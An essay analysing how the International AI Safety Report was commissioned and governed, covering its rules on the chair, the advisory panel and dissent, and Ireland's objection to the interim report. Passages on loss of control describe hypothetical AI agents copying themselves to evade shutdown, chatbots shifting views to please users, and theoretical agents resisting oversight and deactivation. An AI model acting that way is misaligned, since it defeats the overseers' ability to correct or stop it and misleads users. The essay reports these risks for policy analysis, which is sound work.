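# The design of the International AI Safety Report and its focus on the risks of general-purpose AI

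## What the report is and why governments commissioned it

The International AI Safety Report is a series of publications in which independent experts summarise research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they could cause, and how people might reduce it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired every edition through February 2026. About thirty governments agreed to support the work in November 2023, at an AI safety summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park. Government-nominated experts comment on the drafts, and the report contains no policy recommendations.

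### The commission

The British hosts announced the project under its original name on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit, in a short statement titled *“State of the Science” Report* (UK Government, 2023). The thirty or so countries present agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models of the day. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it and promised to staff a secretariat.

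Bengio and his colleagues were to review the latest research on the capabilities and risks of frontier models, within what the hosts called a "narrowly defined scope". They were to summarise existing work rather than produce new findings, point out where more research was needed, make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and publish before the next summit. A panel with representatives from the participating countries would advise them. The hosts also wanted the report to complement work at the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which gave the writers a reason to leave some subjects to others.

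Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told delegates in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) that until that week the world had lacked even a shared understanding of the risks, and that any such understanding now had to keep pace with the technology. A week earlier, he had proposed an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. He said that every country had committed to nominate experts.

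The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives a fuller account. Participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year. They worried that governments had only a fragmented and incomplete picture of frontier AI, and they thought the public would trust decisions about AI safety only if they were based on evidence. Digital ministers also hoped that the report would serve countries not represented at Bletchley. The summary is the host's account of the discussions and rarely attributes views to particular countries. It reports that participants disagreed about priorities without identifying who disagreed with whom.

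### The editions so far

The report did not keep its "State of the Science" label. The first edition was titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) introduced the present title and kept the older one as a subtitle. Two Key Updates followed in the autumn of 2025. *International AI Safety Report: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explained that the field moves too quickly for a single yearly publication, and *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management. The latest full edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

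| Edition | Published | Summit it was meant to inform | Length | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | 90 pages before the references | 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 | 229 pages before the references | 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN |
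| First Key Update | October 2025 | Between summits | Short update | No total given; 42 people listed as chair, writers or senior advisers, plus the panel |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Between summits | Short update | No total given; 37 people listed as chair, writers or senior advisers, plus the panel |
| Second full report | February 2026 | India, 2026 | 156 pages before the references | Over 100 experts, including a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations |

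According to the UK Government's page for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the British government posted the interim report on 17 May 2024, five days before it was due to be delivered in Seoul.

The numbers in the table come from the editions themselves, because other sources give slightly different ones. The 2025 edition lists 96 experts, but the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page that announced it on 29 January, gives 100. The number of founding countries also varies. The hosts listed 28 countries and the European Union under the summit's declaration, and a day later listed 29 countries and the EU under the commission, with Mexico accounting for the difference.

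The headline totals also make the drafting team look bigger than it was. Of the 75 people behind the interim report, 16 made up the writing group. Most of the others advised or commented, and did not necessarily agree with every sentence. Bengio (2024) counted 32 nominated experts and 26 senior advisers in a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

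### What the governments were worried about

On the first day of the summit, the participating governments issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). The declaration is the closest thing the report has to a founding charter, and it covers two sets of concerns.

One set of risks concerns frontier AI, which the governments defined as highly capable general-purpose models, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm, that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They thought harm could come from deliberate misuse, or from models that depart from what people intended and are hard to control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most significant capabilities of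 these models.

The other set is broader and closer to daily life. The governments noted that AI is already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and listed human rights, fairness, accountability, transparency, bias, privacy and data protection among the issues to address. They also raised the risk of manipulated and deceptive content.

The text can be read as giving priority to either the broader issues or the frontier risks. The governments affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of dealing with the broader issues, and one paragraph later they called a deeper understanding of frontier risks "especially urgent". Readers can therefore quote the text in support of a report on discrimination or one on catastrophes. The commission of the following day didn't settle the matter, because it limited the report to frontier models without listing which harms from those models the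 writers should cover.

### Three terms

**General-purpose AI** means AI models and systems, such as ChatGPT, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In the interim report, Bengio and his co-writers distinguish the model, the mathematical engine (GPT-4 for ChatGPT), from the system, the app that people use. A model counts if it can perform many kinds of task or if developers can adapt it to do so. A system counts if it is built on such a model or on a specialised model derived from one. The tasks may all lie within one field, so AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, is one of their examples. Narrow AI, which performs one task or a few very similar ones, does not count. General-purpose AI also needs far less ability than "artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical system that would equal or surpass people at almost every cognitive task.

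This scope is slightly more limited than that of the Declaration, in which the governments had included some narrow systems. Bengio and his co-writers said they focused on general-purpose AI because it was advancing fastest and its risks were less well understood, and also because they had little time.

The governments used the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley without defining it. Here, **catastrophic risks** are the risks of mass harm that the report discusses, namely biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control. For example, a chatbot might help a malicious user obtain a dangerous pathogen that they could not have obtained with an internet search.

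**Loss of control** is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. For example, an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little supervision, might copy itself to new machines each time its operators tried to shut it down. This would be loss of control only if nobody could catch every copy. In May 2024 Bengio and his co-writers reported broad consensus that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it. They found experts divided about how plausible such scenarios are for future systems, when they might occur and how hard they would be to prevent.

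### How a shared document loses its contested parts

A report with this many backers faces the general problem of **dilution**, in which a subject loses space or force when a shared document takes on more subjects and parties.

Space is the simpler of the two issues. Policymakers will read only so many pages, and each new chapter leaves less room in the summary for the existing ones.

A loss of force is harder to see from outside, because it happens through changes in wording. Suppose thirty governments must each approve a sentence, and each independently has a 99% chance of accepting it. All thirty will accept it about 74% of the time (0.99^30). If the sentence is more contested and each government has a 95% chance of accepting it, all thirty will accept it about 21% of the time. A slightly more controversial claim is therefore much less likely to be published. Real governments don't decide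 independently, and they usually bargain over a sentence instead of striking it out, but the version they can all accept tends to be vaguer.

Claims about catastrophe are the most likely to suffer when a committee looks for common ground, because much of the evidence for them concerns systems that do not exist yet. In 2024, the interim report called bias in AI systems a well-evidenced problem but found no strong evidence that the general-purpose systems of the day posed a biological weapons risk. A committee would agree more easily on the first finding than on the second.

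According to the interim report, general-purpose AI research and development takes place mostly in a few Western countries and China. So most of the thirty governments may also have a stronger interest in problems at home, such as biased hiring tools or a lack of computing power, than in frontier models, which are built abroad.

The Bletchley documents may show some softening of the language about control. Sunak, speaking for himself, talked of "losing control of AI completely". The British hosts' summary used the phrase "loss of control", while the text that all the governments endorsed used "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". I think this is weak evidence of softening, since speeches are blunter than diplomatic texts and the same governments accepted the word "catastrophic".

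### The case for a broader report

According to the UK Government's summary of the Bletchley summit, many participants wanted governments to tackle current harms and frontier risks at the same time, and noted that work on one does not exclude work on the other. Some suggested that AI's wider effects on society may be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Some also raised concerns about developing countries, which may lack the means to build AI but will still feel its effects.

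Ministers have returned to that theme in their forewords to the report. In the interim edition, Lee Jong-Ho, then South Korea's science minister, hoped for ways to reduce risks that would suit both developed and developing countries. In the 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw linked AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and asked for fair access to computing power and data.

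There is also a scientific argument for covering a wide range of risks. Bengio wrote in 2024 that the interim report took "a broad view on AI safety", from biased output to loss of control, and he described the field as socio-technical and fundamentally multidisciplinary. The reasoning is that some causes contribute to several harms. A company that rushes out a product to beat a competitor may skimp on tests for both bias and dangerous capabilities, and a report confined to catastrophes could miss that common cause.

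Much of this dispute depends on whether readers' attention is fixed. If a minister will read only ten pages, a page on copyright displaces a page on pathogens. But a broad report may also reach readers whom a narrow one would not. Officials who open it for the chapter on jobs might also read the chapter on biological weapons. So a longer list of topics does not prove that the report dilutes its treatment of catastrophic risks. A better sign would be fewer pages or weaker wording on those risks than the evidence at the time justified.

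### The question

The 2026 edition still covers catastrophic risks, with separate sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Four features of the report's design could explain this: it covers only general-purpose AI, its chair has the final say, its panel comments on the report but does not approve it, and it is not allowed to make recommendations.

The report's design may have kept catastrophic risks in the text, but other explanations are possible. Governments had asked for frontier risks to be covered from the start, so a report without them would not have met its commission. The chair's choices may also have mattered, since a different chair with the same powers might have used them differently. The evidence also changed between 2024 and 2026, and stronger evidence is harder to negotiate away. Because there is only one such report, nobody can compare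 it with one produced under other rules. The remaining option is to follow each rule through the editions and look for places where it visibly determined what was included.

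## The rules of February 2024: who decides scope, wording and dissent

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out "principles and procedures" in 33 numbered paragraphs. They include three of the International AI Safety Report's four design choices: the ban on recommendations, the chair's final say and the panel's advisory role. They do not include the fourth, the restriction to general-purpose AI.

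The UK government posted these rules and named the panel's members on 1 February 2024, about three and a half months before it published the interim report. According to the government's page for the 2025 edition, the chair and the panel agreed the rules. The nominees therefore accepted a procedure that gave them only an advisory role.

According to the UK government's press release of that day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, best practice at bodies such as the IPCC inspired the principles. However, the February rules omit the IPCC's best-known procedure, in which governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. No paragraph of the rules gives a government power over any sentence of the report. Bengio said in the press release that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing", a larger role than the rules gave them.

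### Paragraph 11: no recommendations

Under paragraph 11, reports must stay neutral on policy issues and make no policy recommendations. This helps keep governments' disagreements about regulation out of the description of risks.

A government that opposes licences for AI developers would have a reason to attack a finding about biological weapons if the finding led straight to a recommendation for licences. Without the recommendation, the government can accept the evidence and still decide against licences, so it has less to gain from disputing the wording.

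Neutrality does not protect a finding when officials can see which policy it supports. A finding that nobody can reliably test models for dangerous capabilities is close to an argument for regulation, so a government may resist it. Neutrality can also make writers too careful. They might leave out evidence on whether a regulation worked because it looks like advocacy.

### Paragraphs 16 to 19: the chair decides

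Paragraph 16 gives the chair ultimate responsibility for the report, and paragraph 17 gives him "final decision-making authority" over its scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the final wording. He also appoints the writers and the senior advisers who support them.

This arrangement prevents governments from bargaining over the wording as a committee. A government that wants a vaguer sentence has to persuade one scientist, who can refuse, and it gains nothing by holding out longer than the other delegations. The choice of writers shapes the report even before its wording is discussed. If nobody in the writing group thought loss of control deserved a section, no government would need to ask for that section to be removed.

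Paragraph 5 requires a process that includes experts "across a breadth of views", and Bengio seems to have taken this seriously, judging by the contributors. The 2025 edition lists Sayash Kapoor among the writers and Arvind Narayanan among the senior advisers. Both are Princeton computer scientists known for their scepticism about predictions of AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of such a catastrophe, are also senior advisers. But the list does not show how much each person's comments changed the text.

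The weakness of these rules is that they depend so heavily on the chair. A timid chair could use paragraph 17 to remove catastrophic risks without anyone being able to appeal, while an alarmist one could overstate them, and governments would then dismiss the report as one person's opinion. The rules also contain no procedure for appointing or removing the chair. The British government commissioned Bengio and announced that he would stay on for 2025, so it might influence who controls the wording even though it has no power to change the wording itself.

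Only panel members have a right to record their disagreement in the report, so writers who lose an argument with the chair have fewer options. In each full edition, Bengio and his co-writers say that the writers, under the chair's leadership, had full discretion over the content ("collectively" in 2025 and "jointly" in 2026). Read with paragraph 17, this describes the team's independence from governments and does not give a writer equal standing with the chair.

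### How general-purpose AI became the scope

The term "general-purpose AI" does not appear in the 33 paragraphs. The objective in paragraph 1 refers to "advanced AI systems" without defining them. Under paragraph 4, the report should comprehensively cover the systems "determined to be in scope", and under paragraph 17 the chair determines which systems those are. The restriction to general-purpose AI was therefore his decision.

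Bengio treated it that way in a note at the end of the interim report, where he wrote that he was confident the restriction had been right and left the scope of the next edition open.

Bengio's discretion over the scope was limited, however. The UK Government's commission of November 2023 had already restricted the report to frontier AI, so he would have departed from it if he had used paragraph 17 to cover every kind of AI. He also thanked the panel for its comments "initially shaping the report's scope", so the governments' nominees had some influence on the scope before drafting began.

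The restriction to general-purpose AI blocks requests to cover every kind of AI. The interim report acknowledges that narrow AI can cause biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical advice, and that armed forces use it too. It leaves these systems out and notes that other forums already deal with subjects such as autonomous weapons. Each subject would have needed its own specialists and pages. The restriction lets the chair decline a subject because of the kind of system involved, without having to tell a minister that it matters less than another.

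But the restriction limits which systems the report covers, not which harms. A chatbot can also screen job applications or give bad medical advice, so a subject the writers exclude as a problem of narrow AI can come back as a problem of general-purpose AI. Paragraph 4 makes this more likely because it calls for comprehensive coverage of the risks of any system in scope. A writer who followed it would cover bias, privacy and copyright as well as biological weapons. The restriction will also exclude less over time if companies keep replacing specialised tools with products built on general models.

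### Paragraphs 22 to 25: a panel that advises

Under paragraph 23, the panel consisted of 31 nominees from the participants at Bletchley, including the EU, and one from the United Nations. Each country picks its own nominee. The panel must meet at least twice while each report is being written, with the chair presiding, and it gives feedback on drafts.

Under the February rules, the panel gives governments a hearing but no veto. A veto would let them remove whatever embarrassed them, but if they had no part in the report, they could dismiss it as the work of a few scientists whom the British had picked. Their nominees can correct mistakes about their own countries, and the text should not surprise any minister at a summit.

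Because countries choose the panel's members, many are not independent scientists. The UK Government's list of July 2025 includes France's national coordinator for AI, a deputy general counsel at the US Department of Commerce and a director general at Türkiye's industry ministry. It also includes academics from Brazil, Chile and China. Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony, who was already on the panel in 2024, when Bengio was excluding input from private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest.

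Advice can become a veto in practice if the chair needs the advisers' goodwill. Bengio needed the countries to keep supporting the project after 2024, and a chair in that position might give way on a paragraph to keep a government's support. Governments may also lose interest if their nominees cannot block anything, and send someone junior or nobody. The July 2025 list had two vacancies out of 33 seats, for Australia and the Philippines, which is too few to show a loss of interest.

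### Paragraphs 26 to 30: the secretariat

The secretariat handles the administration, but several of its duties can affect the report's content. Its staff advise the chair on whom to recruit as writers and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. They also collate the panel's comments and coordinate the edits that follow.

Most of the secretariat's staff work for the British government. Its host is the AI Security Institute, a research body within the UK's science department that was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The 2025 edition lists eight secretariat staff from the institute and two from Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec. The 2026 edition lists nine from the institute and five from Mila. The British government has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they choose a long-term international home for it.

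Someone in this position could influence the report without giving an order. Thirty-odd nominees send in comments, and someone has to summarise them. The chair is more likely to change the text if an objection is summarised as a serious concern than if it appears under minor drafting points. Whoever draws up a shortlist of possible writers can also shape the report. As well as hosting, the institute gave comments and feedback, for which the secretariat thanked it in the interim report.

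The institute itself works on the risks of frontier AI. If its staff did influence the report, they probably helped to keep cyberattacks and biological weapons in it, and the inclusion of those risks would be due partly to the host and less to the chair's powers than it seems.

The British government denies on its page for the 2025 edition that any government or company influenced the content. Bengio wrote in his forewords to the interim and 2025 editions that the UK had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". Both have an interest in saying so. Outsiders would need the drafts and comments to check these claims, but the rules do not require anyone to publish them.

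### An objection to a passage on loss of control

Suppose the draft contains a passage on AI agents that might one day evade shutdown by their operators. A panel member from a country with a young AI industry wants the passage removed, arguing that it is speculative and will frighten investors.

The member raises this at a panel meeting, which the chair runs, and the secretariat records it with the other comments. The argument about investors is weak under the rules, because the writers are to evaluate evidence objectively and impartially (paragraph 6). The argument about speculation is stronger, but the writers should also acknowledge the limits of their evidence (paragraph 10) and say where and why experts disagree (paragraph 8). So the natural response to "experts disagree about this" is to describe the disagreement. The writers might add that current systems lack the necessary abilities,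 which would make the passage more accurate and milder.

If the member still wants the passage out, paragraph 31 requires the chair and the secretariat to seek consensus among the panel members. Other nominees now take part, and some may want the passage strengthened. There is no vote. If the talks fail, the chair makes the final decision under paragraph 32, and here he keeps the passage.

The panel then receives a near-final version. Under paragraph 33, a member who still disagrees may have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland's nominee did in May 2024. The rules do not specify who chooses between the two, even though a footnote is more visible because it appears with the disputed passage and few readers reach an appendix. A member may also choose not to have the disagreement noted, perhaps to avoid a public quarrel, so the absence of notes does not prove that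 everyone agreed.

The chair's strength comes from the outcome if nobody gives way. Suppose he values the full passage at 10, a vague version at 4 and no passage at 0, and that the embarrassment of a published dissent subtracts 1. If he refuses to compromise, he ends up with 10 − 1 = 9, so he has no reason to accept the vague version.

If twenty members threatened to dissent together, the embarrassment might subtract 7, leaving the chair with 3 if he refused to soften the passage. The vague version would then look better to him. The numbers are invented, but they show how the rule could fail without anyone breaking it. The chair can hold firm against one unhappy government much more easily than against a bloc. Readers might never learn of such a compromise, because once he had softened the passage, the members would have no disagreement left to note.

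### The same objection under line-by-line approval

At the IPCC, the objection would come up when government delegates go through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. They work by consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence.

The delegate asks to remove the passage. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapters are in the room to defend it, and they can refuse a change that contradicts those chapters. This protects the summary better against false statements than against vagueness or omissions. For example, "AI agents might evade shutdown" could become "some systems may raise issues of oversight", which is true but gives a minister almost no information.

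In the numerical example, a failure to agree under line-by-line approval removes the passage, an outcome worth 0 to the scientists, so they will accept the vague version at 4 even though only one country objected. The scientists have to worry about a deadlock under this procedure, whereas under the February rules the objecting member does.

In the earlier example of thirty governments, about 79% of the more contested sentences would draw at least one objection. Line-by-line approval reopens a sentence for every objection, which adds up over a whole summary. Under the February rules, each objection could instead be recorded as a note in an appendix.

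The IPCC's procedure is less severe than it sounds, because governments do not negotiate the long chapters line by line. They could cut the passage on loss of control from the summary, but it could remain intact in the full chapter. Specialists would still find it there, though ministers would probably miss it because they mostly read summaries.

### The case for government approval

But approval has a large advantage, because it commits governments to the findings. A government that has publicly agreed to a sentence can hardly call it alarmist at the next negotiation, and its critics at home can quote the sentence against it. The delegates also learn the subject by arguing about it.

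The AI report creates no such commitment. Each full edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it (in 2026, "not necessarily"). A minister can praise the report in a foreword without committing to act on it. Panel members are to share and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the British government's list of July 2025. This is a partial substitute, absent from the February rules, and it doesn't bind the governments that nominated them.

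The better procedure depends on what holds governments back. If they have not grasped the risks, they need a frank text, and requiring their approval would weaken it. If they understand the risks but avoid acting on them, an agreed text might do more good, even with weaker wording. For loss of control, the case for a frank text is stronger, because a sentence that every government could sign might commit them to very little. The politics of AI also favor a frank text. After a workshop with Oxford researchers, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) described AI's impacts as harder to measure than those of climate change and more entangled in national rivalries.

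There was also no time for thirty governments to negotiate a summary, which would have taken much of the roughly six months the writers had between the commission and the interim report.

Governments could also give their consent earlier, by approving a report's authors without negotiating its sentences. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* combines a council of 40 member states with a committee of 15 to 20 experts who have no direct ties to government or industry. The UN Secretary-General would draw up a slate of experts from open nominations, and the council would approve it. A hostile council could still reject anyone known for worrying about loss of control, and the passage on that risk would then never be drafted.

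### Whether the rules still apply

The February rules were provisional. Paragraph 14 calls for a review and an update before any further reports, and paragraph 15 limits everything after it to the first two publications: the interim report and the edition planned for the end of 2024, which came out in January 2025. That limit covers the chair's final say, the panel's role and the right to note a disagreement, but not the ban on recommendations, which appears earlier in the document.

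The UK Government's page for the rules showed no revised version by 4 July 2025. Its history listed only the original publication and an update to the list of panel members. Bengio's advisers for the planning phase of the 2026 edition had already started work that February.

Practice still changed in some respects. The OECD joined the panel in time for the 2025 edition. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists reviewed early drafts before a combined draft went to the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. Bengio and his colleagues wrote in that edition that the panel "provided technical feedback only", which describes a narrower role than the advice on content in paragraph 22. The interim report had a section for differing views, but neither full edition lists one in its table of contents.

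The chair kept ultimate responsibility for the 2026 edition, according to its disclaimer. But if nobody renewed the February 2024 rules, a government unhappy with the text could have argued that paragraph 17 had expired and that no published rule gave the chair the final say.

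## The interim report of May 2024 and Ireland's dissent

The interim report was the first test of the February rules. One panel member, Ireland's nominee, still disagreed with the near-final version and chose to have his objections printed.

### Thirteen risks from one kind of AI

Bengio and his co-writers limited the report to general-purpose AI, partly for lack of time, and concentrated on systems at least as capable as the best then available, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. They were much less selective about harms, and their chapter on risks has thirteen sections in three groups.

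| Group | Sections |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; dual-use science |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright |

The sections on cyber offence, dual-use science (research that people can use for good or harm, here mostly biology) and loss of control deal with catastrophic risks. Together they fill about six of the chapter's 27 pages. The section on jobs is about as long as the one on loss of control.

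The interim report acknowledged that some of the malicious uses it covered might not be serious risks at the time, but included them to give a comprehensive overview. This helped keep catastrophic risks in the report, although a long list can also crowd them out. A report limited to well-evidenced harms would still have covered scams but might have left out biological weapons.

The interim report was limited to general-purpose AI, but it did not apply that limit strictly. Its section on bias drew on studies of facial recognition and of software that predicts reoffending, both narrow AI, because that research has a longer history. Its discussion of biology included narrow tools that redesign proteins or predict which mutations would help a virus evade immunity. General-purpose systems can already operate some specialised tools, so a strict limit would have left out part of the danger.

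### The findings on biology, cyberattacks and loss of control

The interim report considered whether AI gives an attacker seeking biological weapons "uplift", meaning that it makes a pathogen easier to obtain than the internet alone does. Few studies had measured this, and their results were mixed. The methods were also immature, and researchers were unsure, for example, whether statistical significance was a good test of danger. A small trial can easily miss a modest effect that would matter a great deal if the result were an epidemic.

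An attacker also needs more than information. They have to synthesise the agent, turn it into a weapon and deliver it, and those steps have historically required hands-on laboratory skill. No study had tested whether AI helped with practical laboratory work. The interim report found "no strong evidence" that current systems posed this risk, partly because there had been so little research. It acknowledged that researchers had scarcely assessed future large-scale threats and could not easily rule them out.

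The interim report also described capabilities that might change its assessment. Experts agreed that a model able to take in images and video would be better at real-time troubleshooting in a laboratory, though nobody had tested this. Language models had already directed laboratory robots in experiments. The interim report did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks, citing a lack of scientific work on them. Later editions do cover chemical weapons.

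The findings on cyberattacks were similar. Models could solve basic security exercises and break into a highly insecure website. In one example, a novice gives a model some security textbooks and points it at a target site, and the model finds a working attack by trial and error. But models failed at tasks with many steps that required planning. The interim report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated attacks and so tip the balance against defenders. The same tools help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities faster, although attackers can still exploit the delay before everyone installs a fix. The report singled out planning as the ability that might let models find and exploit weaknesses at scale without human guidance.

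The interim report gave loss of control the longest treatment of the three. One reason for concern is that AI systems sometimes meet their objectives in unintended ways. Chatbots, for example, get better feedback when they adjust their stated views to match the user's. Some studies suggested that this becomes more common in more capable systems, because they can find more ways to reach an objective. But some newer, more capable systems had been easier to control, because developers had better tools for training and oversight. The report concluded that nobody knew which tendency would prove stronger.

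A more theoretical argument comes from mathematical models of idealised agents. Agents that plan well enough in these models tend to gather resources, interfere with oversight and avoid deactivation, because those actions help with many different goals. But most of this work assumes that the agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue, so the interim report treated the results as suggestive. It added that economic pressure may contribute to a loss of control by leading people to hand over decisions to AI even where this is unwise. It also noted that an irreversible loss of control need not be a catastrophe, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

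### How the writers recorded disagreement

The interim report noted that some experts thought loss-of-control scenarios implausible, some thought them likely, and others thought them unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Within about three pages, it called the risk or its likelihood "highly contentious" three times. According to the report, the dispute persists because researchers have no agreed method for estimating how likely loss of control is, or when AI will have the relevant abilities. The report added that expert opinion offers some guidance in the meantime but cannot replace research.

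The interim report cites a well-known statement in which several hundred AI researchers called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. But it notes that the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control.

This way of writing makes a contested passage hard to remove, but ministers cannot tell how many experts hold each view. They might imagine an even split, or a few dissenters against everyone else. The section on jobs did give some indication, reporting that economists regarded a dramatic collapse in the demand for labour as a relatively fringe scenario. The report gave none for loss of control, perhaps because nobody had good survey evidence or because any estimate would have started a dispute. Bengio wrote in his closing note that he wanted the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling particular studies were.

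The evidence in May 2024 was thin, so the cautious wording does not in itself show that the report was diluted. The placement of the risks is more informative, because AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control all appear in the highlights at the front of the executive summary, where a busy official would see them. Under line-by-line approval, the highlights are where governments would have had their best chance to remove these risks.

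### Ireland's two entries

The dissent is on page 86, after the chair's closing note and before the glossary, under the heading "Differing views". It has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

In the entry on tone, Seoighe noted concern that "the general tone of the report is excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. He thought policymakers might take the report less seriously as a result.

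In the other entry, he asked for later editions to assess the effects of generative AI on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to cover regulatory approaches alongside technical solutions. He also wanted them to explain how human rights assessments could reduce risks before anyone develops or deploys a system, and called the lack of such an explanation a "significant omission".

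The complaint about tone is hard to reconcile with the findings on catastrophic risks, which were fairly reassuring about the systems of the day. It makes more sense given his request for material on regulation. The interim report discussed only technical ways to reduce risk, and found that all of them had limits. It left out policy interventions, although the rules forbid only recommending them. A reader who sees thirteen risks and imperfect technical fixes, with nothing about what laws might do, could well conclude that nothing works. The gloomy tone may have come partly from interpreting policy neutrality too cautiously.

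Seoighe saw value in the project. In a pre-publication interview, the Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, he promised that the report would give policymakers "broad" guidance, and he thought it would be crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate.

He also seems to have got some of what he wanted. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), an interview about the next edition, he described himself as a conduit for Irish AI experts, who had been particularly vocal about fundamental rights. He said that "the team in the UK" had dealt with their objections in later versions of the report, and that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group. He no longer complained about the report's tone, and said its job was to identify what could go wrong.

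The chair published Ireland's objection and kept the text, as the February rules allow, and the writers took up part of the objection in the next edition. A published dissent can therefore influence later editions, because it puts a request on record that the chair will have to consider again a year later. Ireland asked for wider coverage. If many nominees did the same, the list of subjects could grow with each edition, even if the chair never changed the edition they objected to.

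The episode gives little evidence of how the rules would hold up under heavy pressure. Seoighe was one of 32 panel members, supported the report, and did not ask for any particular passage to be removed. Bengio lost almost nothing by printing Seoighe's views. It would be a harder test if a government with large AI companies threatened to withdraw, or if a bloc of nominees objected together.

The page of dissents is also a poor measure of how much the panel changed the report. In the UK government's press release for the launch, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), China's nominee, Yi Zeng, said he was glad that the report had incorporated his major suggestions, from the beginning to the final version, though he did not list them. Australia's nominee, Bronwyn Fox, called the report "brave and insightful" and looked forward to more First Nations voices in later editions. That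 is also a request for wider coverage, but she did not record it as a dissent. Most of the panel's influence probably came through suggestions like Zeng's, made while the report was being drafted.

### Too alarmed or too cautious

Other insiders disagreed with Seoighe about the tone. In the UK government's press release, the nominees of Spain and Israel both called the report balanced. However, press releases usually quote praise, and every expert quoted in this one had worked on the report or advised on it.

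Outside readers tended to notice the uncertainty more than the danger. According to the wire story in rdnewsnow's *No expert consensus on AI risks, trajectory ‘remarkably uncertain’* (2024), experts could not agree on the risk, and it was unclear whether AI would help or harm people. Global News ran the same story as *Will AI help or harm us?*, with "unsure" as the headline's answer. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, called the report the world's "highest-stakes literature review" and summed up its conclusion as a field moving very fast in an unclear direction. These summaries are fair, but they show a risk in recording disagreement so faithfully, since a minister who reads only the headline might conclude that it is too early to act.

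The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin published a commentary that compared the report to the IPCC's work, and it ended the first instalment by quoting the warning about a bleak outlook from Seoighe's objection.

Aryeh Englander reposted the report's key points on LessWrong two days after publication. Many members of the web forum worry about AI catastrophe and might have found the report too mild, but Englander thought it was a good summary and about as close to a statement of expert consensus as anyone was likely to get.

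The chair's own writing offers a case for a stronger text. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the next post on his website after the one introducing the interim report, Bengio argued that people were discussing extreme risks more than before but still not taking them seriously enough. He was writing about the public debate, not his own report, but the argument also bears on the report. In his view, uncertainty about a catastrophe calls for precaution. Someone who agrees could object that the report spent three pages establishing that experts disagree about loss of control, but said too little about why that disagreement is itself alarming.

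The interim report comes closest to making a recommendation in its conclusion, where it invokes the precautionary principle to argue for an urgent effort to build consensus and for spending on understanding and addressing the risks.

### The critique of August 2024

Three months later, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) examined the design of the report in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The 24 authors drew on a July workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had organised. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, had been in the interim report's writing group, and not every author endorsed every point. They considered the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI, but named four limits.

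- **Narrow scope.** The report omits systems that already affect societies on a large scale, such as recommendation algorithms and facial recognition.
- **Attention to risks only.** Many countries and companies care as much or more about the benefits of AI. Pouget and colleagues cited Seoighe's complaint about tone here.
- **Limited inclusion.** Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the UK set the procedures unilaterally and gave the chair full editorial control.
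- **Reliance on published sources.** The writers had no way to use classified or proprietary data, or to take in views from the public.

The British government said that the chair and the panel agreed the rules, which conflicts with the charge that the UK acted unilaterally. Both could be true if British officials drafted the rules and the nominees accepted them, but a country outside the panel had no say either way.

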